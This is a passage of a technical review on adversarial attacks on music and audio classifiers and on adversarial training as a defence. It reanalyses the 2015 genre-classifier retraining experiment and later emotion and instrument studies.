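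The logarithm strongly affects that gradient. If a spectrogram cell holds 20 log₁₀(a), where a is the amplitude, its derivative with respect to a is about 8.7/a, so the same absolute change moves a cell a hundred times further where the music has a hundredth of the amplitude. Gradients through a log spectrogram are therefore weighted towards nearly empty frequency bands, which may be part of why listeners sometimes hear attacks as high-frequency noise in quiet passages. Software usually adds a small constant inside the logarithm, which keeps the derivative finite in silence.

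Perturbing the spectrogram directly is simpler, since the gradient doesn't have to be computed all the way back to the waveform. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, with networks that recognise bird species. Several species can call at once, so this is a multi-label task like music tagging. Many of the perturbed spectrograms correspond to no real sound. A network that withstands every edit within the budget also withstands those that a real sound could produce, but it uses some of its capacity on inputs it will never receive.

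A spectrogram can be smaller than the waveform or about the same size. Prinz and Flexer's has 100 values for every 512 audio samples, but Heinrich and colleagues used 256 mel bands and a new frame every 256 samples, so theirs has about one value per sample.

How large a perturbation ε allows depends on the units of the input. Heinrich and colleagues trained with ε = 0.1 on standardised spectrograms, in which one unit equals one standard deviation, or 13.2 on the original log scale. If that scale is in decibels, as seems likely from the numbers, every cell may change by about 1.3 dB, or roughly 15% in amplitude. On a waveform with samples between −1 and 1, the same ε would allow noise as loud as a lot of music.

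Dettmer and colleagues restrict the perturbation to a filter, meaning one gain per frequency band that stays constant over the whole recording. Their attack starts with every gain hᵢ at 1 and repeats

hᵢ ← clip(hᵢ + α · sign(Σⱼ gᵢⱼ)),

where α is the step size, gᵢⱼ is the gradient for band i at time j, and "clip" keeps each gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The attack has only 128 numbers to change for one of their networks and 64 for the other, so it is much weaker than one that can edit every cell. In return, its results resemble what a different microphone or room does to a recording. Strictly, the chain rule would weight each gᵢⱼ by the spectrogram value it multiplies, and the published update leaves this weight out. It therefore follows an approximation of the gradient.

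### Setting the budget from a signal-to-noise ratio

A training loop can't project onto a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) directly, but the definition SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖) supplies a rule that it can use. Divide both sides by 20, raise 10 to each side, and solve for the perturbation:

‖δ‖ = ‖x‖ · 10^(−SNR/20)

A minimum SNR is therefore equivalent to a Euclidean (l2) budget, ρ, that the program calculates separately for each recording. Kereliuk and colleagues used this equivalence in their attack, and Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) use it in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers* to control the SNR of their training examples directly.

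To project onto this budget, the program multiplies δ by ρ/‖δ‖ if its norm exceeds ρ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the loss is close to linear, the strongest single attack step under a Euclidean limit also changes, to δ = ρ · g/‖g‖, which puts the largest changes where the gradient is largest. In the worked example, the FGSM perturbation has a norm of 0.1 and an SNR of about 16.6 dB. The best Euclidean perturbation of the same norm would lower the score by 0.424, compared with 0.4 for FGSM.

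The same formula covers the maximum-norm rule. Three seconds of music at 16,000 samples a second contain 48,000 samples. If the attack changes each sample by 0.001, then ‖δ‖ = 0.001 × √48,000 ≈ 0.219. If the music has a root-mean-square level of 0.1, ‖δ‖ is a hundredth of ‖x‖, which gives 40 dB, as in the earlier example.

The two limits still allow different attacks. Under the Euclidean limit of 0.219, an attack could change a single sample by that full amount and produce an audible click, which the maximum-norm limit of 0.001 prevents. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) uses both kinds of limit on recordings of spoken commands, with ε = 0.002 for the maximum norm and 0.253 for the Euclidean norm. The Euclidean limit is 0.002 × √16,000, the norm of a perturbation that changes each of the 16,000 samples in a one-second clip by 0.002.

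### One gradient step or many

The number of attack steps decides both how strong the training examples are and how long training takes.

Kereliuk and colleagues had an iterative attack, but it was too slow for training runs of 50 to 200 epochs. They used one step instead. For each recording X in the batch, their program

- draws a label Ŷ at random from all the genres;
- makes the training example X̂ = X + ε∇L(X, Ŷ), which should push the recording towards that genre;
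- updates the network on X̂ with the correct label Y.

The step uses the gradient itself rather than its sign, so ε is a step size and the size of the perturbation varies with the gradient. The published algorithm doesn't project the perturbation into a budget or convert the result into valid sound, although the team's test attack does both. With ten genres, the random label is correct a tenth of the time. The printed formulas for the attack and the update both add the gradient of the loss, which would raise the loss, so the gradient symbol presumably stands for the direction of descent. The team found that the single step often confused the network, though usually not with high confidence.

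Training on single-step examples can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist FGSM but stays, or becomes again, vulnerable to attacks with more steps. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training for images, includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for this reason. The training log reports accuracy on FGSM examples, which can still be excellent when this happens. A small PGD test at regular intervals reveals the problem.

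With several steps, the step size has to suit the budget. If k steps of size η add up to less than ε, an attack that starts from zero can't reach the edge of the budget. An attack that starts at a random point may need to cross the whole range from −ε to ε, which takes steps that add up to 2ε. Heinrich and colleagues therefore set η = 2ε/10 for the 10-step PGD that they used to test their networks. On images with pixel values from 0 to 1, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, which is more than enough to cross the range.

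Hoedt and colleagues used a much larger step on their music emotion models, with ε = 0.001 and η = 0.002. Each step is as wide as the entire range from −ε to ε, so clipping leaves each input value at one of the two limits after every iteration. The first iteration is FGSM, and the other 49 switch individual values from one limit to the other. This is a legitimate way to search because the worst perturbation of a nearly linear loss lies at the limits, but it can't reach values between them. Lu and colleagues avoid choosing a step size by hand by training with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size during the attack.

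### Mixing in clean recordings

Mądry and colleagues replace every training example with its perturbed version, which follows from the minimum-over-maximum objective. Kereliuk and colleagues also update on perturbed examples only. The objective still covers clean performance, because a network that labels the worst version of a recording correctly also labels the clean version correctly. But if the network lacks the capacity to do this for every recording, it may mislabel clean recordings that it would otherwise get right.

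Goodfellow and colleagues combined the two losses:

α · L(f(x), y) + (1 − α) · L(f(x + δ), y)

α was set to 0.5, and no other value was tried. A larger α favors performance on clean examples over robustness. Adversarial training of the spoken-command classifier used ten-step PGD and a "ratio" of 0.5, which presumably means that half of the examples were perturbed.

Training can also use attacks in only some epochs. In every fifth epoch, Hoedt and colleagues update the model on a clean batch, attack that batch, and then update on the attacked version. They use ordinary training in the other four epochs. They chose this interval in preliminary experiments as a compromise between clean performance and robustness. It saves most of the computing time, but nothing in the loss rewards robustness during the ordinary epochs, so their updates can undo part of the robustness gained in the last adversarial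 epoch.

Mixing clean and perturbed examples can go wrong in networks that use batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its values by the mean and spread of the current batch. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) describes two problems from image training. If the attack uses long-run averages for the rescaling while training uses the batch's own statistics, the two gradients don't match and training becomes unstable. If both use the statistics of the same batch, training accuracy becomes unreasonably high, probably because the network exploits information that the batch statistics leak between examples. Shuffling the examples into different subsets before the normalisation prevents the leak. Many music CNNs use batch normalisation, so they are worth checking for the same problems.

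### Several tags at once

For tagging, where each tag k has its own probability pₖ, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy, added up over the tags:

L = −Σₖ [yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

Here yₖ is 1 if the recording has the tag and 0 if it doesn't, so only one of the two terms counts for each tag. A single attack on this loss lowers the probabilities of tags that are present and raises those of tags that are absent, because both changes increase the sum.

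Most tags are absent from most recordings, so absent tags can dominate the loss. Suppose a track has three of 50 tags. The network gives those three a probability of 0.5 each, which is poor, and the other 47 a probability of 0.05 each, which is good. The three present tags contribute 3 × 0.69 = 2.1 to the loss and the 47 absent tags contribute 47 × 0.05 = 2.4, so more than half of the loss comes from tags that the network already handles well. *An Asymmetric Contrastive Loss for Handling Imbalanced Datasets* (2022) makes the same point in general terms. Rare tags are affected most, because training on nearly every recording pushes their probability down.

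*Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification* (2020) addresses this by treating present and absent labels differently:

- for a present tag, the loss is −(1 − p)^γ₊ · log p;
- for an absent tag, it is −q^γ₋ · log(1 − q), where q = max(p − m, 0).

The exponents γ₊ and γ₋ reduce the weight of easy cases, and γ₋ is usually larger. The margin m removes very easy absent tags from the loss. With γ₊ = 0, γ₋ = 4 and m = 0.05, the 47 absent tags in the example contribute nothing, and the three missed tags still contribute 2.1. If the network gave an absent tag a probability of 0.9, that tag would add about 1.0 to the loss.

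Heinrich and colleagues use this asymmetric loss for both ordinary and adversarial training of their bird classifiers. An absent tag with a probability below m has zero loss and zero gradient, so the attack has no gradient to follow to raise that probability. The network therefore learns mostly to keep the tags it should predict and to hold down those it is unsure about. It gets less practice against attacks that try to add a tag it confidently rejects. One could protect against those attacks by building the perturbation with plain binary cross-entropy, or with a targeted loss for the chosen tag, and keeping the asymmetric loss for the update.

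### TRADES: penalising disagreement

The mixed loss asks for the correct label twice, on the clean and on the perturbed recording. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, instead penalise the network when its two outputs differ. Their method is TRADES, and it starts from a simple split of the errors under attack:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

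The natural error is the share of recordings that the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation within the budget can push them across. Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace each part with a smooth loss:

min_θ E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

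The first term rewards correct answers on clean recordings. The second penalizes changes in the output caused by perturbations within the budget, whether or not the original output was right, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. In the worked example, the clean loss is 0.554, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the outputs 0.574 and 0.475 is only 0.020. With 1/λ = 1, the penalty would hardly matter for this recording, and with 1/λ = 6 it would add 0.12.

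The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 photographs, robust accuracy rose from 44.7% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. They recommend values between 1 and 10. The second term needs no label, so in principle a music service could also apply it to its untagged tracks.

The attack in TRADES needs a random start. At δ = 0 the two outputs are identical, so their disagreement is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. An attack that began there would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise before running PGD.

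Heinrich and colleagues adapted the objective to several labels by using the asymmetric loss for both terms, with the network's output for the clean recording as the target in the second. They built the perturbation with a single FGSM step. In their main version, that step raises the classification loss on the true labels instead of the disagreement. This departs from the original method but avoids the disagreement's zero gradient at the clean input.

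A second version attacks the network's embedding, the internal representation from which its last layer computes the labels. The step perturbs the spectrogram to increase the angle between its embedding and that of the clean one. The gradient would again be zero, since the two embeddings are the same at the start. Heinrich and colleagues compute the clean embedding first, then add slight random noise to the weights while they build the perturbation. They adopted the noise to make the network more robust, but it also makes the starting embeddings differ slightly, so the gradient for the single step is no longer zero.

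### Perturbing the weights as well

Adversarially trained networks tend to become more resistant to attacks on their training examples than to attacks on new ones. Wu and colleagues trained a mid-sized image network for 200 epochs. By the end it resisted attacks on 84% of its training images but only about 43% of test images, and its best test result had come at epoch 103. Performance on clean data doesn't reveal this overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that the error on clean validation data stayed flat while the error on attacked validation data kept changing, so they used the attacked data to decide when to stop training.

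Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced, tackles the same problem during training. The idea is that parameters generalise better if the loss stays low when they move a little. Each training step gains a second attack, this time on the parameters:

1. Build the adversarial examples x + δ as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on these examples with respect to the weights w, and take a step v that raises the loss.
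3. Limit the step in each layer l to a fixed fraction of that layer's weights: ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖.
4. Compute the training gradient at the perturbed weights w + v, make the update, and subtract v again.

The limit is relative because the absolute size of a weight matters little in these networks. In a network with rectified units, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged. A fixed limit would be tighter for one version than for the other.

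The input perturbation is different for each recording, but the weight perturbation v is shared by the whole batch. In the image network, weight perturbation raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%. Most of this gain comes from preventing the late decline, according to *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), and a large weight perturbation makes robustness worse because it takes up too much of the network's capacity. Heinrich and colleagues set γ to 0.005 and started weight perturbation after eight warm-up epochs out of 20.

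### What training costs

The computation needed for training can be counted in forward-backward passes, each of which runs a batch through the network and computes gradients. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch. Adversarial training with k attack steps needs k + 1 passes, one for each step and one to update the network on the perturbed batch. An extra update on the clean batch brings the total to k + 2. The counts below follow from the published recipes.

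| Recipe | Attack steps | Passes per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1 |
| Kereliuk and colleagues | 1 | 2 |
| PGD on every batch | 10 | 11 |
| PGD with weight perturbation (Wu and colleagues) | 10 | 12 |
| Heinrich and colleagues, after the warm-up | 1 | about 5 |
| Hoedt and colleagues | 50, in every fifth epoch | 52 in those epochs, 11.2 on average |

The extra pass for weight perturbation adds little to ten-step PGD, and Wu and colleagues report about 8% more training time. It adds proportionally more to single-step training. The count of five passes for Heinrich and colleagues assumes one pass for FGSM, then two each for the clean and perturbed spectrograms, one to perturb the weights and one for the update. Hoedt and colleagues could use 50 steps because their training set has fewer than 300 short excerpts.

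Measured training times roughly match the counts. *Fast is better than free* (2020) gives the slowdown as about k times, and Dettmer and colleagues found that training took up to ten times as long on their larger datasets, including one of instrument notes. Only training is slower, and the finished classifier labels a song as fast as an ordinary classifier does.

Several methods reduce the computation by reusing gradients. One backward pass can compute the gradients for both the input and the parameters, because they share most of the calculation, but PGD training uses only the input gradient from each attack step. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) use both in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. Their method repeats each batch m times in a row, updating both the parameters and the perturbation on each pass. It also divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of passes stays about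 the same as in ordinary training. The *SORA* experiments, for instance, use eight repeats and ten epochs. Shafahi and colleagues report robustness comparable to PGD training on small photographs, and training 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. However, the perturbation is always one update behind, because it is computed before the latest change to the parameters.

Other methods reuse different parts of the computation. YOPO, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, rests on the argument that the perturbation interacts directly only with the network's first layer. It holds the gradient at that layer's output fixed for several attack steps, which avoids full passes through the rest of the network. ATTA, from *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), saves each example's perturbation and continues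 from it in the next epoch, so that a few steps build on all the earlier ones. Random changes to the training examples complicate this. A music classifier that trains on a different ten-second window of a song in each epoch would have to shift the saved perturbation to match the new window, and it would have no saved perturbation for parts of the song it had not yet used.

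## Why did the first music experiment find no benefit?

In 2015, Kereliuk and colleagues retrained two genre classifiers on perturbed music, expecting this to make them harder to fool. Both networks lost seven or eight points of clean accuracy and became hardly any more robust to attack. The team suspected that adversarial examples are packed too densely for training on a sample of them to help. Two features of the experiment seem more likely to explain the result. The training examples were perturbed with a single crude gradient step, and the test allowed perturbations of unlimited size, which no training method could have withstood.

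### The data and the two networks

The retraining experiment used only the Latin Music Database. The team took the first 30 seconds of each track and manually split the tracks by artist, as they had with GTZAN. The training set had about 1,900 tracks and the test set had 646.

Both networks read a plain magnitude spectrogram with 513 frequency bins and a new frame every 23 milliseconds, without mel bands or a logarithmic scale. They differ in how much they read at once:

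- The fully connected network takes one 46-millisecond frame, or 513 numbers, and passes it through three hidden layers.
- The convolutional network takes 100 frames, or 51,300 numbers. It has two convolutional layers of 32 filters each, followed by a hidden layer of 50 units.

The program averages each network's genre probabilities over the whole track. A 46-millisecond frame can contain part of a chord or a drum hit but no rhythm, so the fully connected network probably gets little information about genre from any one frame and depends heavily on the averaging.

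### One step towards a random genre

The published algorithm perturbs each recording with one gradient step towards a randomly drawn genre and trains only on the perturbed recordings. If the plus signs in its printed formulas were followed literally, every update would make the network worse, and it could not have reached the team's reported accuracy of 0.55. The plus signs are almost certainly a notation error, and the team's public code, *dnn mgr*, has a minus sign in the attack step.

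A more important difference is that the published algorithm attacks the network being trained, whereas the code for the fully connected network loads one that has already finished training, attacks it throughout, and trains a new network on the results. The code uses the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, and changes every spectrogram value by 0.25. The lines that would have limited the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) are disabled.

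It isn't clear whether this version of the code produced the published numbers. The *dnn mgr* README describes the repository as unstable research code that may change with the team's experiments. Both versions come up below because their differences matter for explaining the result.

### The results

The team tested each network with the iterative attack from their earlier experiments, this time always aiming for a wrong genre. The attack stopped when the network's average confidence in that genre reached 0.5. The minimum SNR of −300 dB effectively set no limit, since it allows a perturbation with 10¹⁵ times the amplitude of the music. Accuracy is averaged over the ten genres, and SNR is reported only for successful attacks, with the standard deviation across tracks.

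| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | ordinary | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 ± 4.6 dB |
| Fully connected | adversarial | 0.55 | 0.06 | 36.5 ± 5.4 dB |
| Convolutional | ordinary | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.62 ± 5.8 dB |
| Convolutional | adversarial | 0.56 | 0.21 | 9.74 ± 6.4 dB |

After retraining, each network correctly classifies about 45 to 50 fewer of the 646 clean test tracks. That difference is probably too large to be explained by the choice of test tracks, but the team reports only one training run per network, and another run might have given a different result.

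After adversarial training, the fully connected network's score under attack rose from 0.03 to 0.06, or roughly 20 more tracks classified correctly. The convolutional network's score didn't change. Kereliuk and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives "little to no advantage", contrary to their hypothesis.

### What an unlimited attack can measure

Accuracy under attack couldn't have shown a benefit, because an attacker with no limit on the perturbation can subtract the song and add a different one. If the network assigns any recording a genre other than the song's, then some perturbation will make it misclassify the song. The true robust accuracy of any useful classifier is therefore zero in this test, however it was trained.

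The 0.21 for the convolutional network therefore means that the search failed on about a fifth of the tracks, even though a successful perturbation must have existed. The search may have stopped too early. The script for this test allows 50 rounds, but a copy of the attack function in the repository stops as soon as a round raises the confidence in the target genre by less than 0.0001. A gradient-based search could stop well before round 50 if it reached a region where the confidence barely changes.

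A more useful test would have fixed the perturbation budget at, say, 40, 30 and 20 dB and compared accuracy before and after adversarial training at each level. Because the attack stops once it succeeds, the SNR column is the nearest substitute. If training had made a network harder to fool, the attack would have needed larger perturbations and the SNR would have dropped, by 6 dB if the perturbation had to be twice as large.

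The fully connected network shows a drop of 1.3 dB, which corresponds to a perturbation about 16% larger:

10^(1.3/20) ≈ 1.16

The difference between the means is small next to the spread of around 5 dB between tracks. With about 600 fooled tracks per network, it is uncertain by only about 0.3 dB, so it may well be a real difference between these two networks. If the SNRs roughly follow a bell curve, about 5% of the fooled tracks needed a perturbation with an SNR below 30 dB before adversarial training, and about 11% did afterwards. For the convolutional network, the SNR went up by 0.12 dB, so the attack needed a perturbation about 1% smaller.

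The choice of network made a far bigger difference. Fooling the convolutional network took a perturbation with about a third of the music's norm, compared with 1.3% for the fully connected one, although some of that gap may be because the search worked less efficiently on the convolutional network. Some successful attacks changed the music so much that it was hardly the same song. At the lowest SNR, 0.11 dB, the perturbation was about as strong as the music.

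The SNR column supports the team's conclusion that the retrained networks were about as easy to fool as before, but it can't show why retraining didn't help.

### Are adversarial examples too densely packed?

Kereliuk and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may not have helped because the input space has so many dimensions. Adversarial examples would be densely packed in it, and training on a small number of them would not generalise to the rest.

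The idea resembles one from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples for image networks. They suggested that such examples are so rare that they never turn up in a test set, but lie close to nearly every test case, as the rational numbers do among the real numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates this with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost surely irrational, so the classifier looks perfect on any random test set, although there is an error arbitrarily close to every number. The analogy doesn't explain why a network would learn such a strange rule, a question the 2016 paper also raises.

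The networks here compute continuous functions, so if one of them mislabels a recording by some margin, it also mislabels everything close enough to that recording. Its errors therefore fill whole regions. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a review of the competing explanations, counts the finding that adversarial examples form such regions as evidence against isolated pockets. This is encouraging for adversarial training, since correcting one point in a region should also help with its neighbours, whereas correcting any number of isolated points would leave others just beside them.

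High input dimension alone doesn't explain the failure either. The fully connected network takes only 513 numbers at a time, fewer than the 784 pixels of the handwritten digits or the 3,072 values of the CIFAR-10 photographs on which adversarial training helped. The convolutional network has many more inputs than those image classifiers, but one-step training helped Heinrich and colleagues with still larger spectrograms of bird sounds.

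A weaker version of the explanation might hold for the code. Once the attacked network is fixed, the same frame and the same randomly chosen genre always produce the same perturbation. With ten genres, each training frame therefore has at most ten perturbed versions, however many epochs the training lasts. The new network would have seen only a few adversarial points around each frame, but because of how the program made them, not because of the dimension of the input.

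### A fixed target and a single step

Attacking a fixed network could by itself explain most of the result, if the published numbers came from this version of the code. The new network learns to handle perturbations that fool the old one, but the test uses the new network's gradients to find that network's weaknesses, which training never targeted. Perturbations transfer between networks to some extent, so the new network might become a little more robust, and a small gain like the fully connected network's is about what one would expect.

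If the team followed the published algorithm instead, the most likely explanation is that the training attack was too weak. It used one step, while the test attack used up to 50 in the released script and up to 100 in the paper's other experiments. Catastrophic overfitting could then have left the networks vulnerable to the longer attack.

The paper doesn't report accuracy on the one-step examples used for training, which would help to separate these possibilities. High accuracy on those examples, together with the failure in the test, would point to overfitting to the weak attack. Low accuracy would mean that the networks never learned even the easier task, perhaps because they were too small. Robustness requires extra capacity, and a convolutional network with a final hidden layer of 50 units has little of it.

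One-step training can work, as the bird-sound results show, but Heinrich and colleagues combined it with the TRADES penalty and weight perturbation. Hoedt and colleagues later obtained more robust music emotion models with a 50-step attack.

The step may also have been too large. The paper gives no value for ε, and the code uses 0.25 on spectrogram values that haven't been standardised. If the audio samples lie between −1 and 1 and the music has a root-mean-square level of 0.1, the spectrum of one frame has a norm of about 44. A change of 0.25 in each of the 513 bins has a norm of 5.7, which gives an SNR of about 18 dB. This perturbation is about ten times as strong as the average one that fooled the ordinary network. The gradient describes the loss only near the starting point, so a single step that long can easily overshoot. It also raises many nearly silent bins to the same level, and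 the new network may have learned to cope with this crude pattern without becoming less sensitive to fainter, better aimed changes.

### Random labels, impossible spectrograms and missing clean recordings

Three other features of the recipe could have hurt, but each explains less.

Choosing the target genre at random weakens the training attack. The program sometimes picks the correct genre, and when it picks a wrong one, it ignores how close the network is to predicting that genre. Suppose a network gives a track a probability of 0.50 for its true genre, 0.40 for one rival and 0.0125 for each of the other eight. Pushing it towards the rival would be the quickest way to cause an error, but a random draw picks the rival only one time in ten. Steps towards the other wrong genres still help, because raising any wrong genre's probability tends to lower the true one's. The released test script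 also draws its target at random, from the nine wrong genres. Random targets therefore can't be the whole reason why the networks failed the test, since the test attack had much the same weakness but more steps to overcome it.

Training also skipped the step in the full attack that converts the spectrogram into sound and back, so the networks probably used some of their capacity to resist spectrograms that no sound could produce. But the script for the unlimited test also has this conversion switched off. If that script produced the table, training and testing both skipped the conversion, so there was no mismatch to affect the results.

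The lack of clean recordings is a better explanation for the drop in clean accuracy than for the failure under attack. If every training frame carried noise at around 18 dB, clean music would have differed slightly from what the networks were trained on. The code also perturbs the validation data used to decide when to stop training, so the program would have kept the version that did best on noisy frames. But Mądry and colleagues also trained only on perturbed examples and got robust image classifiers, so adding clean recordings to the music experiment's weak training procedure would probably have recovered some clean accuracy without making the networks much harder to fool.

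These explanations are all based only on reading the training procedure and the code. Nobody seems to have rerun the experiment changing one element of the procedure at a time, which would be needed to choose between them.

### The "horse" argument

Kereliuk and colleagues ran the retraining experiment as part of a larger argument about whether music classifiers learn anything about music. Their networks score far above chance. By a binomial test, the probability of guessing that well is below 1 in 10⁶² on GTZAN and 1 in 10²⁹⁰ on the Latin Music Database. Researchers often take such scores to mean that a network has learned features relevant to genre.

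The team objects that a classifier can score well without luck or understanding. A "horse" does so by exploiting characteristics that the training and test recordings share only because of how the dataset was collected and divided. Significance tests rule out luck, but they can't distinguish this kind of exploitation from understanding.

A common reply is that any cue that raises the score is relevant by definition. The team calls this circular, because it uses the high score to prove that the cues are relevant and their relevance to explain the high score. They also point out that people use these systems to find music, so a classifier that relies on cues its users don't care about may fail them however well it scores on a benchmark.

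Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, in *Are deep neural networks really learning relevant features?*, had already questioned two earlier studies that claimed deep networks learn better features for genre than hand-designed ones, because both studies relied on GTZAN. In the 2015 paper they compared the networks with a simple classifier that uses 13 standard numbers describing the broad shape of the spectrum, plus a count of how often the waveform crosses zero. With artists kept separate on GTZAN, the simple classifier beat all but one version of the deep system. On the Latin Music Database it did much worse than the networks. The comparison weakens the claim that GTZAN scores prove deep features are better, but it doesn't show that deep features are useless.

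The team uses adversarial examples to test validity, as Prinz and Flexer later did, and regards them as a more direct version of what Sturm had done with random filters. In related work, Sturm and colleagues could make a deep rhythm classifier either perfect or no better than guessing by changing the tempo of dance recordings by at most 6% without changing the pitch.

The tempo result seems stronger evidence of a horse than the adversarial one. A waltz played 6% faster is still a waltz to a dancer, so a classifier that changes its label is probably relying on the narrow tempo ranges in its dataset. The adversarial result is more ambiguous, because thousands of tiny changes can add up to mislead even a classifier that uses sensible cues. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (2019) goes further and argues that adversarial examples differing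 from the original in only a few input values arise naturally whenever a network divides a high-dimensional space into a limited number of classes.

Relevant and irrelevant cues are also harder to separate than the horse comparison suggests. One explanation in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* is that adversarial examples come from features that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. High-frequency energy, which the team's attacks altered most, could be such a feature in music. It depends on instruments, recording equipment and mixing habits, which differ between genres in the world as well as in datasets. A network that uses it is easy to fool, but it relies on a real difference between genres, unlike a network that recognises four pop artists. The team writes that it has no idea whether its networks exploit irrelevant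 characteristics of the Latin Music Database.

This also limits what the failed retraining adds to the argument. If adversarial training had worked, the networks would have relied less on fragile cues, and their clean accuracy could have dropped as a result. But clean accuracy dropped while the networks stayed just as fragile, so the drop isn't evidence that they had moved to better cues.

Later work has mostly strengthened the suspicion without settling it. The strongest support is Kelly and Chockler's finding that a tiny fraction of a recording's frequencies can be enough to produce its genre label. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018) took a different approach and looked inside the network. In *Understanding a Deep Machine Listening Model Through Feature Inversion*, they trained additional networks to turn the internal features of a singing voice detector back into a spectrogram-like picture.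 Researchers can use this picture to examine what the detector has kept of a recording without having to fool it first.

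## What have later music experiments found?

Later experiments gave better results than the one on genres, in which Kereliuk and colleagues found almost no gain from adversarial training. Hoedt and colleagues used it to make an emotion model clearly more robust, and Dettmer and colleagues did the same for an instrument classifier. Both teams trained on multi-step attacks and tested within a fixed perturbation budget, and both models performed slightly worse on clean examples. The evidence is still limited, because each team tested only against the kind of attack it had trained on, and neither worked with whole songs.

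### Emotion ratings for film music

Hoedt and colleagues tested whether a model that bases its ratings on musical concepts is harder to fool than a black box. They included adversarially trained models mainly for comparison. All the models rate film soundtrack excerpts for anger, fear, sadness, happiness, tenderness, energy, tension and valence (how pleasant the music feels). The dataset has only 360 excerpts, taken from 110 soundtracks and averaging about 17 seconds. The experiments rescale the expert ratings from a range of 1 to 7.83 to a range of 0 to 1.

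The team compared three versions of a VGG-style network, a plain stack of convolutional and pooling layers that takes a log spectrogram of ten seconds of music:

- The direct model computes the eight ratings straight from the network's last features.
- The bottleneck model first squeezes those features into seven numbers and computes the ratings from them with a single linear layer.
- The interpretable model has the same seven-number layer, but its training also pushes the numbers to match musicians' ratings of melodiousness, articulation, rhythmic stability, tonal stability, rhythmic complexity, dissonance and modality (how major the music sounds).

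They trained each model ten times from different random starting weights, always on the same 80% of the excerpts. They used another 10% for validation and the remaining 36 excerpts for testing. They also trained adversarial versions of the direct and bottleneck models, using a 50-step attack in every fifth epoch.

Their attack, an adaptation of the basic iterative method (BIM), raises the squared error over all eight ratings. Changing a rating has no clear point of success, unlike flipping a classifier's label, so the test attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations. It stopped early only if the predictions became perfectly anti-correlated with the true ratings, which probably almost never happened. The budget was ε = 0.001, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was roughly 32 to 37 dB. If every value changes by the full 0.001, the signal's root-mean-square level would be 0.04 to 0.07. That is plausible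 for a music waveform, so the attack probably changed the waveform rather than the spectrogram. Perturbations of this strength are usually audible when compared with the original.

The scores on clean test excerpts are averages over the ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | Training | Correlation with true ratings | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | ordinary | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.01 |
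| Direct | adversarial | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.00 |
| Bottleneck | ordinary | 0.70 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.01 |
| Bottleneck | adversarial | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.00 |
| Interpretable | ordinary | 0.67 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.01 |

Adversarial training lowered the correlation by 0.06 for the direct model and by 0.04 for the bottleneck model. With ten runs each, the averages are uncertain by about 0.01 at most, so random differences in starting weights don't explain the drop. The mean absolute error hardly changed, which is consistent with the lower correlation. A linear prediction with correlation r has a typical error of at least √(1 − r²) times the spread of the ratings. This factor rises by about 9%, from 0.68 at r = 0.73 to 0.74 at r = 0.67. For an error of 0.10, that is an increase of less than 0.01, which rounding to two decimals can hide.

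The choice of excerpts affects the scores more than adversarial training does. When Hoedt and colleagues rebuilt the data splits from earlier research on the same networks, the direct model reached a correlation of 0.88 ± 0.07 instead of 0.73. Some of that gap arises because the earlier setup had no separate test set and used validation data to score the models. The sample of 36 excerpts is also small, and a different 36 might have shown a larger or smaller loss. Soundtracks average about three excerpts each, and the team doesn't mention keeping a soundtrack's excerpts in the same split, so a model may have been tested on music from some of the films it was trained on.

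### How much more robust did the emotion models become?

Hoedt and colleagues measured robustness by how much the attack increased a model's mean absolute error, so a smaller increase means a more robust model. The ordinary direct and bottleneck models had the largest median increases and varied most from run to run. The adversarially trained versions had distinctly smaller increases and varied less. The team shows these increases only as box plots, without giving the numbers, so the order of the models is clearer than the size of the improvement.

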